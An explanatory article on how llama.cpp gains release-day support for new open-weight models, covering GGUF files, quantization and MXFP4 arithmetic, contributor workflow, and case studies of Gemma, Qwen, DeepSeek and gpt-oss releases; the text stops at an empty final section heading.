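# Release-day support for open-weight models in llama.cpp

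## What is day-zero support in llama.cpp, and how is it prepared?

llama.cpp is an open-source program that runs language models on ordinary computers. Georgi Gerganov, a software engineer, released it in March 2023, shortly after Meta brought out its first LLaMA models. Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, recalls that Meta's own code for LLaMA required NVIDIA hardware and that Gerganov's program opened the models to a much wider range of machines. Gerganov's first notes on the project were modest. The aim was to run the model on a MacBook with 4-bit weights, and Gerganov, who had put the code together in an evening, had "no idea if it works correctly".

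llama.cpp runs open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone may download and run. Weights are billions of numbers, so a user also needs an inference engine, such as llama.cpp, to load them and produce output from them. Another engine is Transformers, a Python library from Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most open-weight models. Developers usually write the first public definition of a new model for Transformers. The llama.cpp version is then a second implementation of the same computations, written in C and C++ for a different range of hardware.

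Day-zero support means that an inference engine can run a model on the day its weights are released. Without it, someone who wants to try the model on a laptop has to wait for a programmer to write the missing code.

### Quantized weights in a single file

To run a model, a machine needs enough memory to hold its weights. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. A model with 32 billion weights takes 32 billion × 2 bytes = 64 GB, more than a consumer graphics card or most laptops can hold. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. At an average of 4.5 bits per weight, the same model takes 32 billion × 4.5 ÷ 8 = 18 GB, which fits on a 24 GB graphics card and leaves some room for the working memory a conversation uses.

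The extra half bit per weight is overhead. ZeroEntropy's *GGUF and the K-Quant Family* gives the arithmetic for a common 4-bit format, which groups weights in blocks of 256. At 4 bits each, the weights in a block take 128 bytes. Each of the block's eight sub-blocks also has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit offset for turning the 4-bit codes back into approximate weights, which adds 12 bytes. Two 16-bit numbers for the whole block add another 4, bringing the total to 144 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight.

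Rounding the weights makes the model somewhat less accurate. The usual measures of this loss, according to the documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool, are perplexity (how badly the model predicts a sample text) and Kullback–Leibler divergence (how far the quantized model's probabilities differ from the original's). The 2026 llama.cpp README lists integer formats from 1.5 to 8 bits, so users can choose how much accuracy to trade for memory.

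llama.cpp reads models only from GGUF files. ggml's *gguf.md*, the specification of the format, describes a single file that holds the weights together with the other information an engine needs to load them. This includes settings such as the number of layers, and the vocabulary of the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the units (tokens) that a model processes. The file can also hold the chat template, the rules that turn a conversation into the exact text format the model saw in training. ggml, which gives the format the first letters of its name, is the computation library underneath llama.cpp.

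The file contains the name of the model's architecture, for instance "llama" or "falcon", but not the sequence of computations that leads from input tokens to a prediction. llama.cpp must already have code for that architecture. The ggml developers have considered storing the sequence in the file, so that an engine could run a model without its own implementation. They describe this as a future extension and say the main obstacle is that the format of the computation graph is not settled. Until the file can store the computations, somebody has to write code for every new architecture, and day-zero support requires that code by release day.

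### How contributors add a model

The llama.cpp maintainers list three steps in their guide to adding a model: converting the weights to GGUF, defining the architecture, and implementing its computations. A usable model also needs a tokenizer and chat template that match the original model's, hardware-specific code for any new operation, and a check against the original.

A Python script does the conversion, and much of the contributor's work at this stage is translating names. Developers label their models' weight matrices (tensors) differently, while llama.cpp expects one standard set of labels, so the contributor extends a table that maps one to the other. For example, the normalization weights that MPT, an older model family, stores as `transformer.blocks.{bid}.norm_1` become `blk.{bid}.attn_norm`, where `bid` is the layer number. Some models also need their tensors rearranged or their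 settings adjusted. A close relative of an earlier model needs very little conversion code. In *llama : Support Qwen3 and Qwen3MoE*, the conversion class for Alibaba's Qwen3 inherits everything but the architecture name from Qwen2's.

Next the contributor registers the architecture in llama.cpp's C++ source and writes the computation graph, which specifies the operations to apply to each tensor and their order. Even someone who understands the original Python code well can make mistakes here, because ggml has its own conventions. It lists a tensor's dimensions in the reverse of the order used in PyTorch, the framework in which most developers train their models. The maintainers also warn in llama.cpp's *CONTRIBUTING.md* that ggml's matrix multiplication is unusual. Given matrices A and B, it returns B times the transpose of A.

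The tokenizer needs separate care because a GGUF file holds the tokenizer's data, but llama.cpp processes text with its own tokenization code. The ggml developers caution that the result may be less accurate than the original tokenizer's. Errors are easy to miss because the program still runs and the model still writes fluent text, but its answers get worse because it receives token sequences unlike those in its training. A faulty chat template, such as one that omits the marker that opens the user's turn, causes similar problems.

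ggml has a separate backend for each kind of hardware or interface, such as CUDA for NVIDIA's graphics processors, Metal for Apple's, and Vulkan for those of many makers. The llama.cpp README lists 17 backends, three of them still in progress. A model that uses only operations ggml already supports should run on the main backends straight away. If a model needs a new operation, developers must write code for it in every backend that is to run it. The same is true of a new number format for weights, such as the MXFP4 format of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

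The maintainers ask contributors to start with CPU support and leave CUDA and other backends to later pull requests (proposed changes that take effect when a maintainer merges them). Anyone who adds an operation must also add test cases to `test-backend-ops`, which checks that different backends give consistent results.

The last step is to compare the converted model with the developer's reference code, using the scripts in llama.cpp's *Model Conversion Example*. The contributor runs the original model and saves its logits, the raw scores it assigns to every possible next token, then runs the GGUF version and compares the two sets of scores. If they disagree, the contributor revises the conversion or the graph and tries again. The scores need not match exactly, since the maintainers know of existing models with small numerical differences that do not affect the quality of the text. They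 advise checking the previous model in the family first, so that contributors don't search new code for the cause of an old discrepancy. Once the scores match closely enough, the contributor can quantize the model, measure its perplexity on a standard text collection and upload the GGUF files to Hugging Face.

### An easy model and a hard one

The amount of work depends mostly on how new the architecture is. On 14 August 2025, Google released Gemma 3 270M, a small model with 270 million weights. It has the same architecture as the other Gemma 3 models (Lacombe and Kenealy, 2025, *Introducing Gemma 3 270M*), which llama.cpp could already run. The code identified the size of a Gemma 3 model from its number of layers, but its list of known sizes had no entry for the new model's 18 layers. On release day, llama.cpp developer Daniel Bevenius added the entry in two lines of code, and described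 this as "the only change required" (Bevenius, 2025, *llama : add 18-layer model type for Gemma 3-270m*).

In the two-line change, Bevenius had entered the wrong size, 537M, and llama.cpp's benchmarking tool displayed the model as "gemma3 ?B" until a later commit, *llama : fix incorrect model type for Gemma 270M*, corrected the size.

Qwen3-Next, from Alibaba's Qwen team, and Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, were much harder to support. In ordinary attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones, the work per token grows with the length of the text. These two models replace attention in most of their layers with a fixed-size summary that they update as they process the text. ggml lacked several of the operations needed to compute that summary. A pull request of November 2025, mirrored by DajanaV (2025), added them, including CUMSUM, which computes running totals,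 TRI, which works on the triangular half of a matrix, and SOLVE_TRI, which solves a triangular system of equations. The maintainers could merge the model code only after these operations were added.

Support then reached different machines at different times. On 28 November 2025, a collaborator, CISC, wrote in a llama.cpp discussion that the CUDA backend still lacked CUMSUM and TRI, so llama.cpp would run those operations on the CPU. This gives the right answer, but usually more slowly.

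In 2026 contributors were still writing faster code for layers of this kind. They combined the whole update into one operation, the gated delta net, and wrote a separate version for each backend. The Vulkan version, in the llama.cpp commit *vulkan*, handles vectors of length 32, 64 and 128 and passed all 13 of its tests on an AMD graphics processor. The Metal version, in *llama : enable chunked fused GDN path*, handles only lengths 64 and 128.

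### Three conditions for day-zero support

Since support can arrive in pieces like this, an announcement of day-zero support may mean more or less than a user expects. A usable definition is that the code is in llama.cpp's main branch by release day, GGUF files are available that day, and the output is correct.

An open pull request does not meet the first condition. Skilled users can build the program from it, but everyone else relies on merged code. The second condition matters because users can convert the weights themselves, but must first download them at full size. For the 32-billion-weight model above, that means downloading 64 GB to obtain an 18 GB file.

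Correctness is the hardest condition to judge. A reasonable reading is that the unquantized GGUF version agrees closely with the reference code, and that the tokenizer and chat template give the model the text format it was trained on. Requiring identical output would be too strict, because quantization changes the weights on purpose and even an unquantized conversion may differ slightly. Mistakes in the tokenizer or template often appear only when many people use the model, so a release can seem to meet the condition on its first day and later turn out to have failed it. Speed is not a condition, so a model that falls back to the CPU for some steps still has day-zero support.

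Gemma 3 270M shows how the conditions apply. Bevenius's change is dated the day of the release. In *Gemma 3-270m*, a collection of GGUF files from ggml-org, the organisation behind llama.cpp, the two base models were last updated on 14 August and the two instruction-tuned models, which are meant for chat, on 15 August. Those dates record the latest change, so the chat models may have been available a day earlier. The wrong size label affected how a tool identified the model, and the commit that corrected it mentions no fault in the output.

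### Working before the release

A model with a new architecture needs more than a two-line change on release day. Whoever adds support needs the weights, or at least the reference code, in advance, and the model's developer usually wants both kept secret. Xuan-Son Nguyen, a Hugging Face engineer who works on llama.cpp, described the arrangements in an article on Hugging Face on 20 February 2026. That same day, ggml.ai, the company of llama.cpp's founding team, announced that it was joining Hugging Face.

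Nguyen writes that the participants had to sign non-disclosure agreements before anyone could start on a new model. They also had to set up separate communication channels between the model's developer and ggml, between ggml and Hugging Face, and between the developer and Hugging Face. Nguyen thought this risked duplicated effort, misunderstandings and delay. From then on, a single channel between Hugging Face and the developer was to replace all three, leaving more time for coding and testing before each release.

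This is one participant's account. Nguyen, who welcomed the merger, does not name any developers or say how far ahead of a release the work begins. llama.cpp's tools are consistent with this account, though. The conversion scripts have a setting, `UNRELEASED_MODEL_NAME`, for models whose Transformers code is not yet public. That setting would be of little use to someone who worked only from published files.

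Anyone may propose the code. A model developer's staff have the weights and know the architecture better than anyone outside, but they may not know ggml, and they cannot merge their own work unless they are also llama.cpp maintainers. The maintainers know the engine but depend on the developer for early access. So do Hugging Face engineers, some of whom know llama.cpp just as well. Nguyen, for example, began contributing to it in late 2023, joined Hugging Face in August 2024, and has since worked on support for Gemma 3, Llama 4, Mistral Small and GLM-4V, among others.

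The rules for contributors are largely the same on every route. The llama.cpp maintainers require tests showing that a change harms neither perplexity nor speed, and they merge a pull request after the people responsible for that part of the code have approved it. In their experience, most of the work on a feature comes after the merge, so a newcomer who submits a large piece of code must find an established collaborator willing to look after it in the long term. For a model developer's engineer who will soon move on to the next model, finding that collaborator may be harder than writing the code.

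As of February 2026, the maintainers also rejected pull requests written wholly or mainly by AI, but contributors could use AI as an assistant if they disclosed it and could explain every line. The project's Vulkan commit for the gated delta net lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author.

Volunteers need no agreement with anyone, but before a release they have to work from whatever is public. For Qwen3.5, a collaborator with the username pwilkin had already opened pull requests when, on 9 February 2026, another contributor submitted a version checked on both text and images against preview weights from the Qwen team. That contributor, JJJYmmm (2026), in *[MODEL] support qwen3.5 series*, had meant to build on pwilkin's work but found that, without the real weights, it still needed a lot done, including image support and the vocabulary. Gerganov merged JJJYmmm's version the next day.

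## Were Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek models ready on release day?

llama.cpp had code for most of the Gemma and Qwen models below by the day they came out. Code for DeepSeek-V3 arrived about ten days after the model's release, and code for Qwen3-Next took more than two months.

| Model | Release | Code merged | Who wrote the code | Missing at first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25 December 2024 | 4 January 2025 | Stanisław Szymczyk | Multi-token prediction; the model's memory-saving form of attention |
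| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 4 January 2025, as part of V3 | Szymczyk | As for V3 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 March 2025 | 12 March 2025 | Xuan-Son Nguyen | Image input outside a demo program |
| Qwen3 | 29 April 2025 | Early April 2025 | bozheng-hit (named as co-author) | Labels for model sizes |
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | Late November 2025 | pwilkin | CUDA code for two operations |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | 10 February 2026 | JJJYmmm | Some speed optimisations |
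| Gemma 4 | 2 April 2026 | 2 April 2026 | Nguyen | Audio; correct handling of some text and tool use |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | By 4 December 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 4 December 2026 | By 4 December 2026 | Unknown | Too early to tell |

Merged code is only the first of the three conditions for day-zero support. Most of the problems with these releases involved the third, correct output.

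### Gemma

Google announced Gemma 3 on 12 March 2025, in sizes from 1 to 27 billion weights. *Introducing Gemma 3* (Farabet and Warkentin, 2025), the announcement, listed nine tools that could run or train the models, including Google's own C++ engine, Gemma.cpp. llama.cpp was not on the list, but it could run Gemma 3 that day.

Nguyen, whose GitHub username is ngxson, wrote the text and image code separately. The three larger models accept images, but llama.cpp needs a second GGUF file for this, containing the part of the model that turns a picture into vectors the language model can process. In the pull request for the image code, *clip : Experimental support for Gemma 3 vision* (2025), Nguyen linked to ready-made files from ggml-org and warned that the feature was mostly a demo. It worked only in a new command-line program, not in llama.cpp's server, which other applications connect to.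 When a user asked about the server a week later, another suggested KoboldCpp, a separate program whose developers had already built Nguyen's code into their own server.

Text support therefore met the conditions on merged code and files, but image support met them only for people willing to use a demo. Neither Google's post nor the pull request mentions early access, but Nguyen probably had it, because the code and the converted files were ready on announcement day.

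Gemma 4 followed on 2 April 2026. Nguyen opened the pull request *model: support gemma 4* (2026) that afternoon and merged it the same day. It covered images and the family's mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which uses only a few of the many small sub-networks, or experts, in each layer for any one token. The user osanseviero approved it with "lgtm" (looks good to me) just after the merge. This is presumably Omar Sanseviero, whom the developer guide *Introducing Gemma 3* (Sanseviero and Schmid, 2025) lists as a member of Google's technical staff.

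Many people install llama.cpp from numbered builds, and the newest one, b8635, predated the merge. Anyone who loaded a Gemma 4 file in it got an "unknown model architecture" error. Unsloth, a company that publishes GGUF files and software for running them, switched its installer to compile llama.cpp from the latest source code, then switched back the same day when build b8637 included support for the model.

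The first version had no audio input. Nguyen told a disappointed user that audio support would come in a follow-up. By 12 April, other contributors had approved Nguyen's test for images and audio together, *mtmd: add gemma 4 test* (2026).

Faults in the text handling took more work. By 7 April a developer of another program that uses llama.cpp had listed seven follow-up patches for Gemma 4. Several corrected the tokenizer, including how it split line breaks. Another changed a setting that a reviewer had questioned in the original pull request. Models often expect a special token at the start of a text, and Nguyen's conversion code told llama.cpp not to add one because the chat template already did. The reviewer objected that the setting was there for people who use a model without a template, for example to continue a text. Nguyen answered that the tokenizer in Transformers did not add the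 token either, and the reviewer dropped the objection. Within days the maintainers changed the setting to "true" and added code to handle GGUF files made with the old value. Nguyen had compared the port with the reference code, as the project's guide recommends, and the comparison had supported the old value.

Tool use had more serious problems. When a model calls a tool, such as a web search, the program has to put the result back into the conversation in the format the model learned. Google's formatting guide places Gemma 4's tool results inside the model's own turn, but llama.cpp put them in the user's turn. llama.cpp also failed to recognise one of the markers at which the model should stop, so the model sometimes kept writing after calling a tool. *common : add gemma 4 specialized parser* (aldehir, 2026) fixed both problems on 4 April.

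The same pull request dealt with a fault in the chat templates that came with the models, rather than in llama.cpp. In its guide, Google tells developers to keep the model's reasoning between tool calls, but these templates discarded it. aldehir wrote an alternative template that keeps it. Two users reported far better results with it, though neither gave measurements.

Gerganov had described this kind of problem on 30 March, three days before the release, in a comment that Willison reproduces in *9 posts tagged "georgi-gerganov"*. He was explaining why local models often do badly in coding agents, programs that let a model edit files and run commands. He wrote that a long chain of components by different developers, including the agent, the chat template and the engine, lies between the user's request and the model's answer. He added that what a user sees is "with very high probability still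 broken in some subtle way".

Such faults can be hard to trace. In one case, raised in the discussion of aldehir's fix, the 26-billion-weight Gemma 4 model kept skipping its reasoning when people ran it from Pi, a coding agent, though the 31-billion-weight model did not. One user, sashoism, gave the original 16-bit weights the same instructions in Transformers and saw the same behaviour, which suggested that neither quantization nor llama.cpp was the cause. After opening its reasoning section, the model assigned a probability of 0.99999 to closing it immediately. Removing the special token at the start of the text lowered that probability to 0.62. Adding a greeting before Pi's instructions also brought the reasoning back. Gerganov wondered whether a note in Google's documentation about an "empty thinking token" was relevant, but was not sure what the note meant.

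Gemma 4 had merged code and files on release day, and many people could chat with it. But it failed the stricter test of correct output, particularly for tool use, partly because of material that Google had supplied.

### Qwen

Alibaba's Qwen team did not always have llama.cpp support ready on release day. In March 2024 it released its first MoE model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, for Transformers and vLLM, an engine used mainly on servers. The team wrote in its release history that llama.cpp support would come soon.

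llama.cpp had code for Qwen3 about three weeks before the models came out on 29 April 2025. The change, *llama : Support Qwen3 and Qwen3MoE*, added one architecture for ordinary (dense) models and one for MoE models, both close to Qwen2. The main new step was in attention, where a model compares a query vector for the current token with key vectors for the earlier ones. Qwen3 first divides each query or key vector x by its root mean square, √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n), then multiplies each element by a learned weight. This keeps vectors with large magnitudes from dominating the comparison. llama.cpp already had functions for this and every other step, so the two computation graphs took about 250 lines and no backend needed new code.

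The commit lists a GitHub user, bozheng-hit, as co-author but gives no employer, so it doesn't show whether the Qwen team wrote the code. Someone with inside knowledge almost certainly did, since the models were unreleased. Willison (2025) supports this in *Qwen 3 offers a case study in how to effectively release a model*, written on release day, which says that Qwen had worked directly with almost all the popular engines and calls the result "an extraordinary level of coordination". Willison's list, taken from Qwen's README, also included Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for running local models, and MindIE, apparently for Huawei's chips. In Willison's experience, developers usually published weights that suited one kind of hardware, generally NVIDIA's, and waited for volunteers to convert them for everything else.

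Willison had used the models for only a few hours, running the 32-billion-weight version through Ollama as a 20 GB download. His praise is good evidence that people could get Qwen3 running on the first day, but much weaker evidence that every engine handled the models correctly.

Qwen3-Next was released that September, but llama.cpp didn't support it until late November, after contributors had added the operations that ggml lacked and pwilkin's version could be merged into the main branch. Early access alone would not have made this work unnecessary, but it could have let contributors do some of it before the release.

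This work helped with Qwen3.5, which uses similar layers. JJJYmmm, who wrote the version that Gerganov merged, called pwilkin's code "a huge stepping stone". Work on llama.cpp also changed the weights that Qwen published. While trying to speed up Qwen3-Next, Nguyen had found it awkward that its weights packed several matrices together. JJJYmmm saw this and wrote that "we decided to simplify it in the official weights", which suggests that JJJYmmm was on the Qwen team or worked closely with it.

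Gerganov's review led to another change. Some layers in these models have fewer key heads than value heads (heads are parallel copies of the same computation), so several value heads share each key head. Suppose there are two key heads, K1 and K2, and four value heads. The original weights pair K1 with V1 and V2, and K2 with V3 and V4, which requires the keys in the order K1, K1, K2, K2. ggml's built-in repetition produces K1, K2, K1, K2. The Qwen3-Next code worked around this by making rearranged copies every time the model ran, which wasted work. JJJYmmm changed the conversion script so that the GGUF file stores the value heads as V1, V3, V2, V4, which lets the built-in repetition produce the right pairs without those copies.

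For Qwen3-Next, the same fix would have broken files that people had already downloaded. Qwen3.5 was not out yet, so there were no such files. This is a practical advantage of working before a release, separate from having support on the first day.

By December 2026 Qwen was getting much of the support work done in public before a major release. In August it had published Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which it called an early preview of the Qwen4 architecture, as quoted by Willison. When Qwen4-35B-A3B followed on 4 December, llama.cpp already had a computation graph named Qwen4-Exp. According to Local Model Watch's *llama.cpp v1.1.1リリース* (2026), a summary of that day's llama.cpp release, the new model needed only a chat template, a vocabulary and a parser (code that separates reasoning and tool calls from the rest of the output) in addition to that graph.

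ggml-org had GGUF files ready, and oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) reports that the model ran in llama.cpp from the first day. Nguyen was among the authors of Hugging Face's launch post, *Welcome Qwen 4* (2026). The release met the conditions on code and files. If Gemma 4 is a guide, any faults in templates or tool use will take a few days to come to light.

### DeepSeek

Willison was already trying out DeepSeek-V3 on 25 December 2024, but llama.cpp could not yet run it. llama.cpp's conversion script stopped with an error because it did not recognise the model's architecture. A fix reached the main branch on 4 January 2025.

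Szymczyk's *llama : Add support for DeepSeek V3* builds on llama.cpp's existing code for DeepSeek-V2. V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model, but it scores its experts with a different function and adds a correction to the scores when choosing among them. Szymczyk added the new function and the correction, along with V3's chat template and rules for splitting text into tokens.

Some users did not wait for the merge. *DeepSeek V3 GGUF* offered files that worked only with the open pull request, and these had to be remade when some tensor names changed. V3 has 671 billion weights, so at 4.5 bits each it takes 671 billion × 4.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 377 GB, far more memory than an ordinary computer has.

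The first version also left out two features. One was multi-token prediction, an extra module that predicts more than one token ahead and can speed up generation. The other was V3's memory-saving attention method, which stores compressed keys and values for earlier tokens. llama.cpp could compute the same results without it, but long conversations took far more memory. Contributors added the method in spring 2025, in llama.cpp's *llama : DeepSeek V2/V3 MLA implementation*.

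There is no sign that DeepSeek helped add V3 support to llama.cpp. DeepSeek says in its model card that it "partnered with open-source communities and hardware vendors" so that people could run V3 locally, but this could refer entirely to other engines. The commit credits Szymczyk, and the publisher of the GGUF files thanks a user called Fairydreaming for the same pull request. This looks like volunteer work that began once the weights were public.

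DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made the company widely known, on 20 January 2025. R1 was trained from V3's base model and kept its architecture, so the code from 4 January could run it on release day, without any visible cooperation between DeepSeek and llama.cpp. If V3 and R1 had come out together, R1 would have been late as well. Other developers also benefited from the code, because Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 is a scaled-up version of V3 (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*).

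DeepSeek's newer models have not had that head start. V4.1-Flash, announced on 10 September 2026, belongs to a new architecture family. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes separate encoder and decoder parts, attention layers that reuse one another's stored data, and Engram, a huge table in which the model looks up short sequences of tokens. An engine has to implement all of these before it can run the model in full.

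SGLang's *Day-0 Model Support* lists V4.1-Flash under its release date, so at least one server engine was ready. DeepSeek (2026) named two partner products in its announcement, WorkBuddy and OpenCode, and did not mention llama.cpp. llama.cpp did come to support the model. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* explains how to run an October update of the model with software based on llama.cpp, and the llama.cpp release of 4 December reduced the memory that one part of the model needs. It is unclear when llama.cpp first ran the model, so V4.1-Flash cannot count as a case of day-zero support.

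Release-day support would have helped fewer people anyway, because the smallest version in Unsloth's guide needs about 122 GB of memory, plus 111 GB of disk space for the Engram table.

### Models revealed by their code

llama.cpp's developers work in public, so code for an unreleased model can give it away. Qwen seems to have accepted this. In early April 2025 anyone who read llama.cpp's code could learn that Qwen3 was coming, in dense and MoE versions, and Willison found that a pull request for MLX, Apple's machine-learning library, had revealed it even earlier. The llama.cpp code did keep one thing back. Its list of known model sizes had no entries for Qwen3, so the code did not show how large the models would be.

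JJJYmmm was even more open, naming the series in the title of the Qwen3.5 pull request, calling the models "upcoming" and describing architectural details that pwilkin had not been able to get right.

Nguyen hid Gemma 4 until the last moment. The pull request was first titled "fix gguf conversion for audio/vision mmproj", and its description mentioned only a conversion bug. Nguyen renamed it after the merge, but the commit kept the old title. The non-disclosure agreements Nguyen had described in February would explain the secrecy, though the pull request doesn't mention one.

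Because of this secrecy, the code arrived too late for that day's first build, and outside contributors could not look for mistakes until the public had the model. Qwen3.5 also had only a day of public review before its merge, but its reviewers could still change the file format without breaking anyone's copy of the model.

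## How did gpt-oss come to run in llama.cpp on its release day?

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Both are text-only mixture-of-experts models. For each token, the smaller model uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion weights, and the larger uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion. *Introducing gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025) lists llama.cpp among the platforms the company had "partnered ahead of launch" with. Google had left llama.cpp off the corresponding list in its Gemma 3 announcement five months earlier.

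llama.cpp had code for both models that day. Willison, in *OpenAI’s new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*, counted 48 commits to 83 files. The version in Homebrew, a tool that many Mac users install software with, did not have the new code yet, and Willison hoped it would follow within a day or so. Qwen3, by comparison, had needed about 250 lines for its computation graphs and nothing new in the backends.

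### What llama.cpp lacked

llama.cpp could already run other mixture-of-experts models, but gpt-oss had several features that ggml and llama.cpp did not support. One was MXFP4, the 4-bit format in which OpenAI published most of the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the others.

Attention sinks change how the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. Normally, each attention head gives every token a score s, then divides exp(s) by the sum of exp(s) over all the tokens to get that token's share of attention. The shares add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something. gpt-oss also gives each head a learned number b and adds exp(b) to the sum. If there are two tokens, both with a score of 0, and b is 2, each token's share is 1 ÷ (7.39 + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.11 instead of 0.5. A head can therefore give the text almost no attention when nothing in it is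 relevant.

The experts use a modified version of the SwiGLU activation function. Standard SwiGLU multiplies two transformed copies of the input. OpenAI's version also limits extreme values and adds a residual connection, which carries one of the copies past the multiplication. An engine that used standard SwiGLU would run without an error but compute slightly wrong numbers in every layer.

The last big item was a parser for harmony, the chat format OpenAI trained the models on. The model assigns each message to a channel: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for tool calls, and "final" for the answer to the user. An engine has to separate the channels, or the user sees the reasoning and the markers mixed into the answer. The engine also has to remove the reasoning from earlier turns before the conversation continues.

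### How MXFP4 stores a weight

MXFP4 belongs to a family of formats in which each block of numbers shares one scale. *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (2023) defines each number as the scale times its own small element. *MXCode* (2026) describes the standard version of MXFP4, in which a block has 32 four-bit elements and one 8-bit scale. A block therefore takes 32 × 4 + 8 = 136 bits, or 17 bytes, which is 136 ÷ 32 = 4.25 bits per weight.

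*Golden Ruler* (Vasilev, 2026) describes an element as one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit. An example is the element 1101 in a block whose scale byte is 122.

- The first bit is 1, so the number is negative.
- The next two bits, 10, are binary for 2. The format subtracts 1 from this, which gives a factor of 2¹ = 2.
- The last bit adds a half to 1, giving 1.5. The element is therefore −1.5 × 2 = −3.
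- The scale is always a power of two, and its byte has an offset of 127. A byte of 122 means 2⁻⁵, or 1/32.
- The weight is −3 × 1/32 = −0.09375.

The file sizes match this arithmetic. ggml-org's GGUF version of gpt-oss-120b takes up 59.02 GiB (63.4 billion bytes) for 116.83 billion weights, or about 4.34 bits per weight. The average is above 4.25 because only the experts use MXFP4. ggml-org stores most of the other weights in an 8-bit format that averages 8.5 bits with its scales. OpenAI counts 114.71 billion weights in the layers that contain the experts and 2.12 billion in attention and the embeddings (the tables that link tokens to vectors), so the expected average is (114.71 × 4.25 + 2.12 × 8.5) ÷ 116.83 ≈ 4.33 bits. The remaining difference is probably due to a few tensors that ggml-org stores at 32 bits.

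### Why llama.cpp kept OpenAI's 4-bit weights

Most developers leave quantization to others, but OpenAI had already quantized gpt-oss's expert weights to MXFP4. It did the last stage of training with the weights in that format, so the model could adapt to the rounding.

Without MXFP4 support, llama.cpp users would have had to convert the weights to another format. Expanding them to 16 bits would have lost nothing, but the larger model would have taken up about 234 GB. Rounding them again, into one of llama.cpp's existing 4-bit formats, would not have made the file smaller, and it would have changed the weights OpenAI had trained and tested. None of those formats has the same levels as MXFP4, whose elements can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign. A few of them also have unevenly spaced levels, but the most common ones space them evenly. Sixteen evenly spaced levels from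 −6 to 6 are 0.8 apart, so 0.5 would become 0.4 and 3 would become 2.8.

The maintainers copied the expert weights across instead. "We just trust that OpenAI did a good job", Gerganov wrote, as quoted in *Gpt-OSS-20B-MXFP4-GGUF*, a user's conversion of the smaller model. After trying other ways of handling the experts, that user also recommended leaving them unchanged. ggml-org rounded most of the remaining weights from 16 bits to 8. These are under 2% of the weights in the larger model and about 9% in the smaller one, and 8-bit rounding usually does little harm.

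### Who did the work

The code to support gpt-oss went into llama.cpp as pull request #15091. The maintainers announced it in *readme : update hot topics* with a link to an NVIDIA post, labelled "Collaboration with NVIDIA".

The commit message, preserved in a mirror of the *quantize* documentation, names three people. Nguyen and Diego Devesa, a maintainer known on GitHub as slaren, are listed as co-authors of the whole change. Devesa is also credited for the MXFP4 code in ggml and, with Gerganov, for the new activation function. Gerganov is not in the final list of co-authors, probably because he submitted the pull request. GitHub does not normally list the main author of a change as a co-author.

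The contributors wrote versions of the new operations for CPUs, CUDA, Metal and Vulkan at the same time, although the project's guide advises starting with the CPU alone. One of the operations adds a separate constant, or bias, for each expert the model selects. SYCL, a backend used mainly for Intel's graphics processors, didn't support the gpt-oss operations until build b7406, about 1,200 builds after the 20 August build.

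NVIDIA's part is less clear. Its post for PC users lists two recent contributions to llama.cpp and ggml: CUDA Graphs, which let a program submit a long sequence of operations to the graphics processor at once, and changes that reduce the CPU's work. These speed up many models, and the post does not link them specifically to gpt-oss. In a second post that day, NVIDIA wrote that it and OpenAI had worked with llama.cpp and several other projects on optimisations. The commit message mentions a fix to CUDA Graphs, which the expert biases had disabled, but does not name who made it or identify anyone as an NVIDIA or OpenAI employee.

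All three organisations therefore describe a collaboration, and the documented authors of the code are llama.cpp's own people. NVIDIA engineers may have advised, tested or written parts of it. OpenAI does not say what it supplied before the launch either, but the commit message contains some strong hints:

- One step is "compat with new checkpoint". A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights, so the contributors probably received more than one version before the release.
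- Another is "logits match with latest transformers code", which suggests that they were checking their results against a Transformers implementation that was still changing.
- Several steps have pull request numbers between 1 and 13, when llama.cpp's public numbering had passed 15,000. The work almost certainly took place in a separate repository, presumably a private one.

These fit the confidential arrangements that Nguyen described in February 2026.

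### Speed on ordinary hardware

The gpt-oss models run quickly for their size because they use only a small fraction of their weights for each token. In *llama.cpp guide*, Willison ran the smaller model on a laptop from a 12 GB file. The other llama.cpp figures below come from the project's own guide to gpt-oss and from users who replied to it.

| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Reported by |
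| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | NVIDIA RTX 5090, 32 GB | Up to 256 | NVIDIA |
| gpt-oss-20b | AMD RX 7900 XT, 20 GB | About 94 | A user of llama.cpp |
| gpt-oss-20b | MacBook Pro with M2 chip, 64 GB | About 82 | Willison |
| gpt-oss-20b | NVIDIA card with 12 GB, 16,000-token context | 67 | A user of llama.cpp |
| gpt-oss-120b | NVIDIA RTX 5090, with part of the model on the CPU | About 30 | llama.cpp |

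People measured these figures with different settings and builds, so the figures are not a fair comparison of the machines. NVIDIA's figure is a best case, and the company does not say which program produced it.

The last row depends on splitting a mixture-of-experts model between the graphics card and main memory. A user can keep the attention layers, where speed matters most, on the card and leave many of the experts in main memory. According to the llama.cpp guide, this lets the 120b model run with only about 8 GB of video memory, provided that main memory can hold the rest. This slows the model. The owner of the RX 7900 XT saw the 20b model drop from about 94 tokens per second to 60 with the experts of four layers on the CPU, and to 20 with the experts of all 24 layers there.

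### Faults in the response format

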